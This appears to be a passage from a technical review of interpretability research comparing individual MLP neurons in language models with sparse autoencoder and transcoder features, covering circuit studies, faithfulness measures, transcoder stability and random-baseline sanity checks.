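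The two results are compatible because any single bigram is rare. An AUC of 0.988 means that a random other token outranks a random occurrence of the bigram 1.2% of the time. In a million tokens of ordinary text, about 12,000 other tokens would outrank a typical occurrence. A neuron can therefore separate the bigram from most text even though nobody would guess the bigram from the neuron's top examples. The match rate was higher, at 20.1%, in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons.

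### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

A classifier shows that neurons contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Arora and colleagues tested use directly, on four kinds of sentence in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb:

| Sentence beginning | Verb | Altered beginning | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
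| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each kind, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 new pairs to test it. Their measure m is the score the model gives the correct verb minus the score it gives the other form. If M is the full model, C the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated, then

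Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness, but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If m is 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for the model without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

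Testing each neuron separately would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each one's effect from gradients and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They first used integrated gradients, the method used to identify the supposed "knowledge neurons". They started from the neuron's activation in the altered sentence, rather than from zero, and moved it in ten steps to its activation in the original. The neuron's score is the average gradient of m over these steps times the total change in activation.

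This method produced the hundredfold difference in size between circuits made of neuron activations and circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Earlier comparisons had treated the output coordinates as "neurons", which made neurons look much worse than learned features. The output lies in the residual-stream basis, which in theory has no special axes, so the comparison also partly tests for the random-direction illusion. If any set of axes were as good as any other, the two kinds of circuit should have been about the same size.

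Circuits built from neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP (relevance patching), which computes a single gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and the sigmoid factor inside SiLU fixed at their values for the given sentence.

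A gated neuron then computes s·g·u, where s is the fixed sigmoid and g and u are the gate and up readings. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives s·g·u both times, so the two credits add up to twice the activation. RelP halves them. For the earlier neuron with a gate reading of 3 and an up reading of −2, the activation is about −5.7, and each reading gets about −2.9. (Golden's method, by contrast, freezes the whole gate output and gives the gate reading no credit.)

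Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons, and ran the final test on the original model. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect. This count treats one neuron at two token positions as two, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each position. RelP also worked better than integrated gradients when both methods were given only the original sentences, without the altered versions.

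The other neurons keep their average values, so the 200 neurons don't do everything needed to produce a verb. If the averages come from similar sentences, they carry what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit then only has to supply the difference between singular and plural.

The connections between neurons also far outnumber the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Neurons in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models kept much the same activations when the researchers preserved only a small subset of the contributions from earlier neurons and attention and replaced the rest with averages.

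Agreement circuits in other models are small too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks them through the training of the Pythia models, counting the fewest top-ranked neurons that are at least 50% necessary and sufficient at the subject's position. In Pythia-1b, this number was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The circuit did not shrink steadily, but 20 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were in it at step 50,000, and 18 were in the final circuit.

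### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next traced a task with an intermediate step, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work had used learned features to find the same categories in a different model.

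They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the dataset's 50 questions.

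These interventions show that the model uses the groups and roughly what it uses them for. They are weaker evidence about individual neurons, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by how meaningful their descriptions were. Even the chosen neurons don't always match their group's name. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un".

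### Addition with 28 neurons

A neuron can also respond to seemingly unrelated texts while doing the same job each time. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and times of day. For the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does not move around a circle to find the answer, even though it represents the months in one.

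To show this, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the residual stream that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model answered February. Copying in the other direction, from the August question into an addition problem, raised the probability of 14 and, oddly, of 114. The model sometimes adds correctly but picks the wrong month. For month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the sum is 30), copying recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases.

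The sum first appears after the MLP in layer 18, where 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons write it. Separate groups of these neurons track the sum with different periods, such as 2, 5 or 10. Period 2 distinguishes even sums from odd ones, and period 5 gives the remainder after dividing by 5. A sum of 14 is even and leaves a remainder of 4, so its last digit must be 4. Longer periods are needed to tell 14 from 24.

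When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of transcoder features that copy these neurons, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The sum probably also affects the answer by other routes, since Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times its normal strength to steer answers through the periodic directions these neurons write to.

The texts that activate one of these neurons could include calendar questions, clock times and sums. A rater who sorted them by topic might call the neuron polysemantic, even though it helps add two numbers in every case.

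### Finding groups without choosing a task

All of these studies began with a task that people had picked. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from ten million varied prompts instead. For each prompt, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the predicted token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups they call communities.

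To test a community on new prompts, they zeroed its neurons and checked that the prediction changed substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Separately, they zeroed the other neurons in the same layers and checked that the prediction stayed about the same (at most 0.2). They always left on seventeen neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median KL divergence was:

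| Change in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Zero the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Zero everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| Zero everything except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons thus accounted for nearly all of the relevant computation. When only the six and the always-on neurons were left in those layers, zeroing any one of the six barely changed the prediction. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

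Communities of up to 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A single community explained the contribution of at least 12 layers for 3.3% of prompts, so most explanations are partial. Shilov and colleagues note that their method examines only the last token position and can miss groups, so some of the roughly 90% of prompts without an explanation may also depend on few neurons.

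The communities mostly do simple things. A language model classified 42.3% of a large sample of them as completing common phrases, such as "make up", and only 3.7% as retrieving or computing something. As a check, Shilov and colleagues looked for the addition neurons. Their 40 top-ranked neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 relevant to plain addition and 14 of the 15 relevant to weekday questions. The totals of 28 and 15 suggest that weekday questions use only about half of the addition neurons.

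### Strong activations are easier to explain

The evidence for and against neurons conflicts less once we separate strong activations from weak ones. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge can tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons matched transcoder features when the texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but their scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

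Strong activations also have more influence on the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range across texts. The bottom matters because gated neurons can be strongly negative. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. If a model depends mainly on strong activations, circuits can be small and readable even though most of a neuron's activations are weak and hard to explain.

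Other models also depend on weaker activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needs 21.5%. Although the share falls with size, the largest Gemma model still needs about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. An account limited to the most extreme activations would therefore leave out much more of what a Gemma model uses than of what Qwen uses.

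Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is much easier to rule out than text on a related subject. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most such a replacement could repair. They conclude that most neurons have one role or one dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

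Cammarata gives a similar estimate for Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how far down the activation range one looks. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Whether these all count as one job depends on how broadly the job is defined.

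We can also describe a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

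Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than saying that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron that responds to Korean text on one occasion and an HTTP request on another would usually not count toward that 1%, because the two rarely occur together.

Neurons can be useful for some purposes even if they don't have a single meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' write vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

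### A small circuit doesn't give its neurons one meaning

Suppose a neuron responds to both plural subjects and Korean text. Only the first response matters in a test of English subject-verb agreement, so the neuron can still belong to a small, faithful circuit. The attribution method would not reveal the second response either, because it uses the difference between the neuron's activations in the singular and plural versions of a sentence, and anything the two versions share cancels out.

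A circuit can also combine several polysemantic neurons to represent something that none of them represents alone. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three active polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and none dedicated to "red". Each neuron has several possible meanings, but the combination may narrow them to one.

To learn whether a neuron has one meaning, researchers have to follow it across many kinds of text. To learn whether a circuit explains a task, they have to check that it recurs across examples and differs from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran these two checks on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as the circuit. The units were either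 single neurons or larger components (attention heads and whole MLP layers):

| Measure | Method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
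| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The larger components recur across examples mostly because every task uses them. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but most of their neurons change from one example to the next.

This may be consistent with the stable agreement circuit of about 200 neurons, because the circuits here are much larger. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 23,000 to 35,000. If about 4% of those recur, each example shares roughly 900 to 1,600 neurons with the task's other examples, several times the size of the agreement circuit. A task could therefore have a stable core of neurons plus many others with small effects that vary by example. Ablating the recurring neurons generally hurt performance more than ablating random ones, so the core usually matters. In one task, which requires the model to work out which of two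 people receives something, ablating them made no difference.

Which neurons make up a circuit also depends on the method used to find them. For the same task, integrated gradients and RelP found neuron circuits with an overlap of only 0.16 (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either). Both circuits could still be useful if the neurons are as interchangeable as the six behind "an", but then neither would be the only set of neurons that performs the task.

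Learned features did not solve the problem in Gemma-2-2B, the one model where Li and Subramani tried them. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific to their task as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

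## What do learned replacements for the layer add?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders need separate training for every layer, while neurons are already part of the model. That training is worthwhile only if the learned features describe something about the layer that its neurons leave out or mix together.

### Copying a vector or copying a function

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector h from the model, such as an MLP layer's output, and tries to return the same vector:

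z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Entry z_j is the activation of feature j. Row j of W_enc is the feature's encoder, the direction it reads, and column j of W_dec is its decoder, the direction it writes. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations and λ sets how strongly training favours having few of them. An SAE often has 16 to 64 times as many features as h has entries. Newer versions limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each token, and JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

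A transcoder has the same two steps, but it reads the MLP layer's input x and has to produce the layer's output:

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The transcoder is trained to predict the layer's output from its input x, with the loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. It therefore describes which inputs lead to an output vector as well as the vector itself, while the SAE describes only the vector.

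In the three-neuron layer from the first section, for example, the input (2, 1) turned on neurons 1 and 2, whose contributions (2, 0) and (0, 2) added up to (2, 2). An SAE is given only this output, which also equals twice neuron 3's write vector, (1, 1). The sparsity penalty favours this second explanation because it needs one feature instead of two, even though neuron 3 was off. A transcoder can rule it out because it computes its features from the layer's input, for which neuron 3's pre-activation is −1.

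Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to describe connections that hold for all inputs. Suppose researchers train one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and find that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature in one sentence. The link passes through the MLP's Jacobian, which changes with the input, so it may be absent in the next sentence. With transcoders in both layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

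z_i (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the earlier feature's decoder and e_j the later feature's encoder. Only z_i depends on the text. The same kind of calculation, applied to the token embeddings, identified a surname feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer without running any text: its top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". But the dot products describe the transcoder's weights. They describe the MLP layer only to the extent that the transcoder copies it on all inputs.

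In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at keeping the model's loss low with few active features. The researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have worsened the SAEs' results.

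### Factoring activations or weights

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation approximates a matrix A, which holds the activations of a layer's neurons over many tokens, as a product ZY. Each column of Z is a group of neurons that fire together, and Y, which has no negative entries, records how strongly each group is active on each token. In tests on MLP layers, these groups matched labelled concepts better than the features of two SAEs did. They also steered generated text at least as well as a standard method that requires labelled examples. Like an SAE, the factorisation describes the activations but not how the layer computes them.

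Parameter decomposition, one of the four families of methods in the survey by Shi and colleagues, splits the trained weights into components. The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer also come directly from the weights, but only for one output direction at a time.

### A test with known answers

Researchers normally can't check whether learned features match the layer's real parts. They can in the Sparse Transformer, because each MLP layer's output for a token is a non-negative combination of just eight neurons' write vectors, drawn from a fixed list of 8,192. The assumptions behind SAEs therefore hold exactly for these layers.

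Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every true write vector, they found the learned decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity. These similarities averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. With four or sixteen active features, or with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, transcoders scored between 0.559 and 0.720 and SAEs between 0.365 and 0.469. The transcoder did better in every setting, though its task seems harder, since an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce.

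Neither method recovered the layer's own parts well. Both did better than chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24, but a cosine of 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The transcoder's normalised squared error was nevertheless only about 0.01, so a replacement can reproduce nearly all of a layer's output from parts that differ considerably from the layer's own.

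The test also suits transcoders in that the true parts are single neurons that read the input and write a vector, as transcoder features do. It can't measure how well transcoders would recover features that a layer spreads over several neurons.

### Features that copy single neurons

Researchers have no list of the true features in an ordinary model, but they can compare the learned features with the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 published transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

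Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to give each gated neuron a single encoder. Let g be the neuron's gate reading and u its up reading. When g is large, the activation is close to g·u, which equals ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)². A strongly positive activation therefore depends mostly on g + u, and a strongly negative one on g − u. So they count each neuron as two units, one that reads along the sum of its gate and up vectors and one that reads along their difference.

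They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron. (Some of their results use 0.6.) In Gemma 3 4B, the best match for a random direction would be below 0.1. The table gives the share of all feature activations that come from neuron features, averaged over each half of the model:

| Model | First half of layers | Second half |
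|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, sparser transcoder | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B, denser transcoder | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser transcoder | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, denser transcoder | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% |
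| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski's main claim is that over half of the activations in late layers come from neuron features. By this average, the claim holds for seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is higher at some depths. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, it rises from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion, using the 0.6 threshold. Early layers usually have fewer neuron features, and in Gemma 3 4B the share starts near zero. In circuits built from transcoder features, neuron features made up at most a third of the features in the early layers.

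In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, only 7% to 11% of a transcoder's features are neuron features, but these fire more than ten times as often as the others on average. Neuron features are also more selective than the neurons they resemble. In layer 22, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron.

### Does the replacement respond to changes as the layer does?

A transcoder can give the right output for an input and still respond wrongly when the input changes. Suppose we replace the three-neuron layer with a single feature that reads (0, 1) and writes (2, 2). For the input (2, 1), the feature's activation is 1 and its output is (2, 2), exactly the same as the layer's. But if we raise the second input coordinate by 0.1, the layer's output changes by (0.1, −0.2), while the replacement's changes by (0.2, 0.2).

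Jacobian alignment measures this kind of error. It is the cosine similarity between the layer's Jacobian and the replacement's, with each matrix flattened into a vector. Here it is −0.22. In a transcoder, each active feature adds the outer product of its decoder and encoder vectors to the Jacobian, so researchers can calculate the alignment for any group of features.

For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an alignment of about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. Across six Gemma transcoders, the remaining features' alignment was about 0.1, according to an appendix. In late layers, the same number of strongly active neurons, with no additional training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. Neither can score 1, because a few dozen features can't match every direction of the layer's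 Jacobian.

This is strong evidence that most of the other features don't follow the layer's response to small changes. It doesn't show how those features behave under large changes, such as swapping one word for another. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only this first-order agreement.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's arithmetic experiment gives one reason for caution. Of the 87 transcoder features that write to the directions holding a sum in Llama 3.1 8B, 63 closely matched a neuron's write vector and 24 did not. Removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect on addition, so they consider these features artefacts of training. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, while removing all 87 lowered it to the 30.6% mentioned earlier. These two figures should be about equal if the 24 contributed nothing, so the 24 seem to matter when the others are missing.

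### Training again from a different start

If a feature belongs to the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as stable if the other run had one with a similar encoder and decoder (both cosines above 0.7):

| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
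|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At a transcoder width of 256,000, about 89% of neuron features were stable, compared with about 3% of other features. Making the transcoder 32 times as wide only roughly doubled the number of stable features, to about 20,480, the number of signed neurons the layer already has.

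The other features also depended on their encoders' random starting directions. After training, the median cosine between their encoders and those directions was 0.48, and many of the encoders had hardly moved. The encoders of neuron features, by contrast, were typically almost perpendicular to their starting directions.

Both findings depend on the transcoder's training method. With JumpReLU, a transcoder of about 262,000 features had 67,000 stable ones but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 80% of the stable features were not neuron features. Most of its working features also moved well away from their starting directions, including those that were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other stable features are. This matters because most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU.

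How closely a transcoder's encoders match neurons depends partly on where training starts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders of a TopK transcoder along neuron directions, 92% still had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron after training, compared with 11% after random initialization. The final loss was about the same, so reconstruction error does little to determine which encoder directions a transcoder learns. A match with a neuron is also less informative if the encoders were initialized along neuron directions.

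If a learned replacement misses a neuron, that neuron may still be important. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary gated MLP, with the same width and design as a layer of Gemma 3 4B, to reproduce that layer's output. It recovered only 72.6% of that layer's neurons, mostly the more active ones.

### Why pruned neurons predict better but reconstruct worse

A layer pruned to its strongest activations and given a linear correction beats transcoders on KL divergence but has a much higher FVU. The correction is ŷ = Ay + b, where y is the summed contribution of the surviving neurons and A and b are trained.

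Pruning removes thousands of weak contributions. The correction can rescale what is left but can't restore information that only the removed neurons carried, so FVU stays high. The low KL divergence suggests that the later layers depend little on this information, but reproducing it still lowers the squared error that a transcoder is trained to minimize.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the correction a second matrix, applied directly to the layer's input. The correction could then make up for some of the missing output, and FVU fell, but KL divergence did not.

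Rescaling alone may account for much of the benefit in Gemma 3. Those models normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which is probably why the pruned layers had an FVU above 1 without a correction.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence but describe no such training for the transcoders. This difference could explain some of the neurons' advantage. Some transcoders also did better than pruned neurons on one measure of how completely a circuit accounts for a prediction. With 10 to 100 active features per token, the transcoders in Gemma Scope, a collection published by Google DeepMind, scored higher, but the TopK transcoders did not.

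### What transcoders separate that neurons mix

As described in the previous section, transcoder features are easier to interpret than neurons across the full activation range, and the features' top examples match bigrams far more often.

The advantage on bigrams depends on the training method. A Matryoshka transcoder is trained to work also when only a small part of its feature list is used. For Qwen 3 4B, the chosen feature's top example contained the right bigram for 21.7% of bigrams with a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% with a plain TopK transcoder, although both detected bigrams about equally well.

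The translation of the Russian word for "red" shows how a transcoder can combine neurons. Of the three polysemantic neurons mentioned earlier, one responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". One TopK transcoder had features whose top examples contained only "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski could approximate the decoder of one such feature as

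0.68 w₁ + 0.38 w₂ + 0.15 w₃ + 0.09 w₄

where w₁ and w₂ are the write vectors of the "red or transparent" neuron and the colour neuron, and the other two belong to more weakly active neurons. The combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for w₁ alone. The second neuron seems to settle which of the first neuron's meanings applies.

Supporters of transcoders hope to find features like this one, but it is a single example. In the Gemma Scope transcoder, the circuit for the same prompt contained only neuron features related to the three neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features as units.

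Splitting a neuron's activations into readable groups may not require a transcoder either. The researchers used k-means clustering to group the strongest activations of 50 neurons by which other neurons were active at the same time. A language model matched texts to the right group 93% of the time, compared with 94% for groups based on the features of a TopK transcoder.

The main results come from base models (not yet trained as assistants) with ordinary dense MLP layers. In a preliminary test on a mixture-of-experts layer with 131,584 neurons, only 25.6% of the neurons had a matching feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which makes transcoders impractical for mixture-of-experts models like this one.

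### Can random features score as well?

High scores for readability and concept detection are the usual evidence that SAEs find real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs need to learn their directions to get such scores. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B with either the encoders or the decoders fixed at random directions. In a milder version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

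| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoders near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoders fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoders fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, the researchers try, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language. The SAE whose decoders stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated readability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

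No single random baseline matches trained SAEs on every test. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as random baselines matching trained SAEs because they take the best baseline for each test. In 30 comparisons across two models, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, detected concepts significantly better in 21 and edited facts significantly better in 20. Training therefore helps, but less than one would expect if these scores measured how well an SAE had found the model's features.

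The version that keeps decoders near their random start also leaves them room to learn. The sum of 0.8 times a random direction and 0.6 times a true feature direction stays within the limit, and its cosine with the true feature is about 0.6, which is higher than SAEs achieved on average in the Sparse Transformer. Fixed decoders are a stricter baseline, and fact editing became clearly worse with them.

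Synthetic data gives more direct evidence because its features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active in each vector. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

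In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced features about as readable as those from trained transformers. A random network still passes on information about its input tokens, so a feature can follow a readable pattern in the text even though the model has learned nothing.

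The benchmarks may be part of the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. It found that the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. A gap such as 0.69 against 0.72 is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs can't work.

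They did not test transcoders and don't claim that the same gaps would appear there. Transcoders recovered the Sparse Transformer's neurons better than SAEs did in every setting, which is a reason to expect a difference. But the objection to the scores applies to any large set of learned features. With tens of thousands to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance, so a transcoder's detection score also needs to be compared with a baseline. The neurons are one such baseline, and transcoders did not beat them on the 113 detection tasks mentioned earlier.

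Both methods are also unstable between runs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, in runs with limited computing power, decoders from different starts were barely more alike than random ones, although reconstruction seemed to have converged. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same divide in SAEs trained on an MLP layer's output as in their TopK transcoders. In a second run, 83% of the features that matched a neuron reappeared, compared with 1.2% of the rest.
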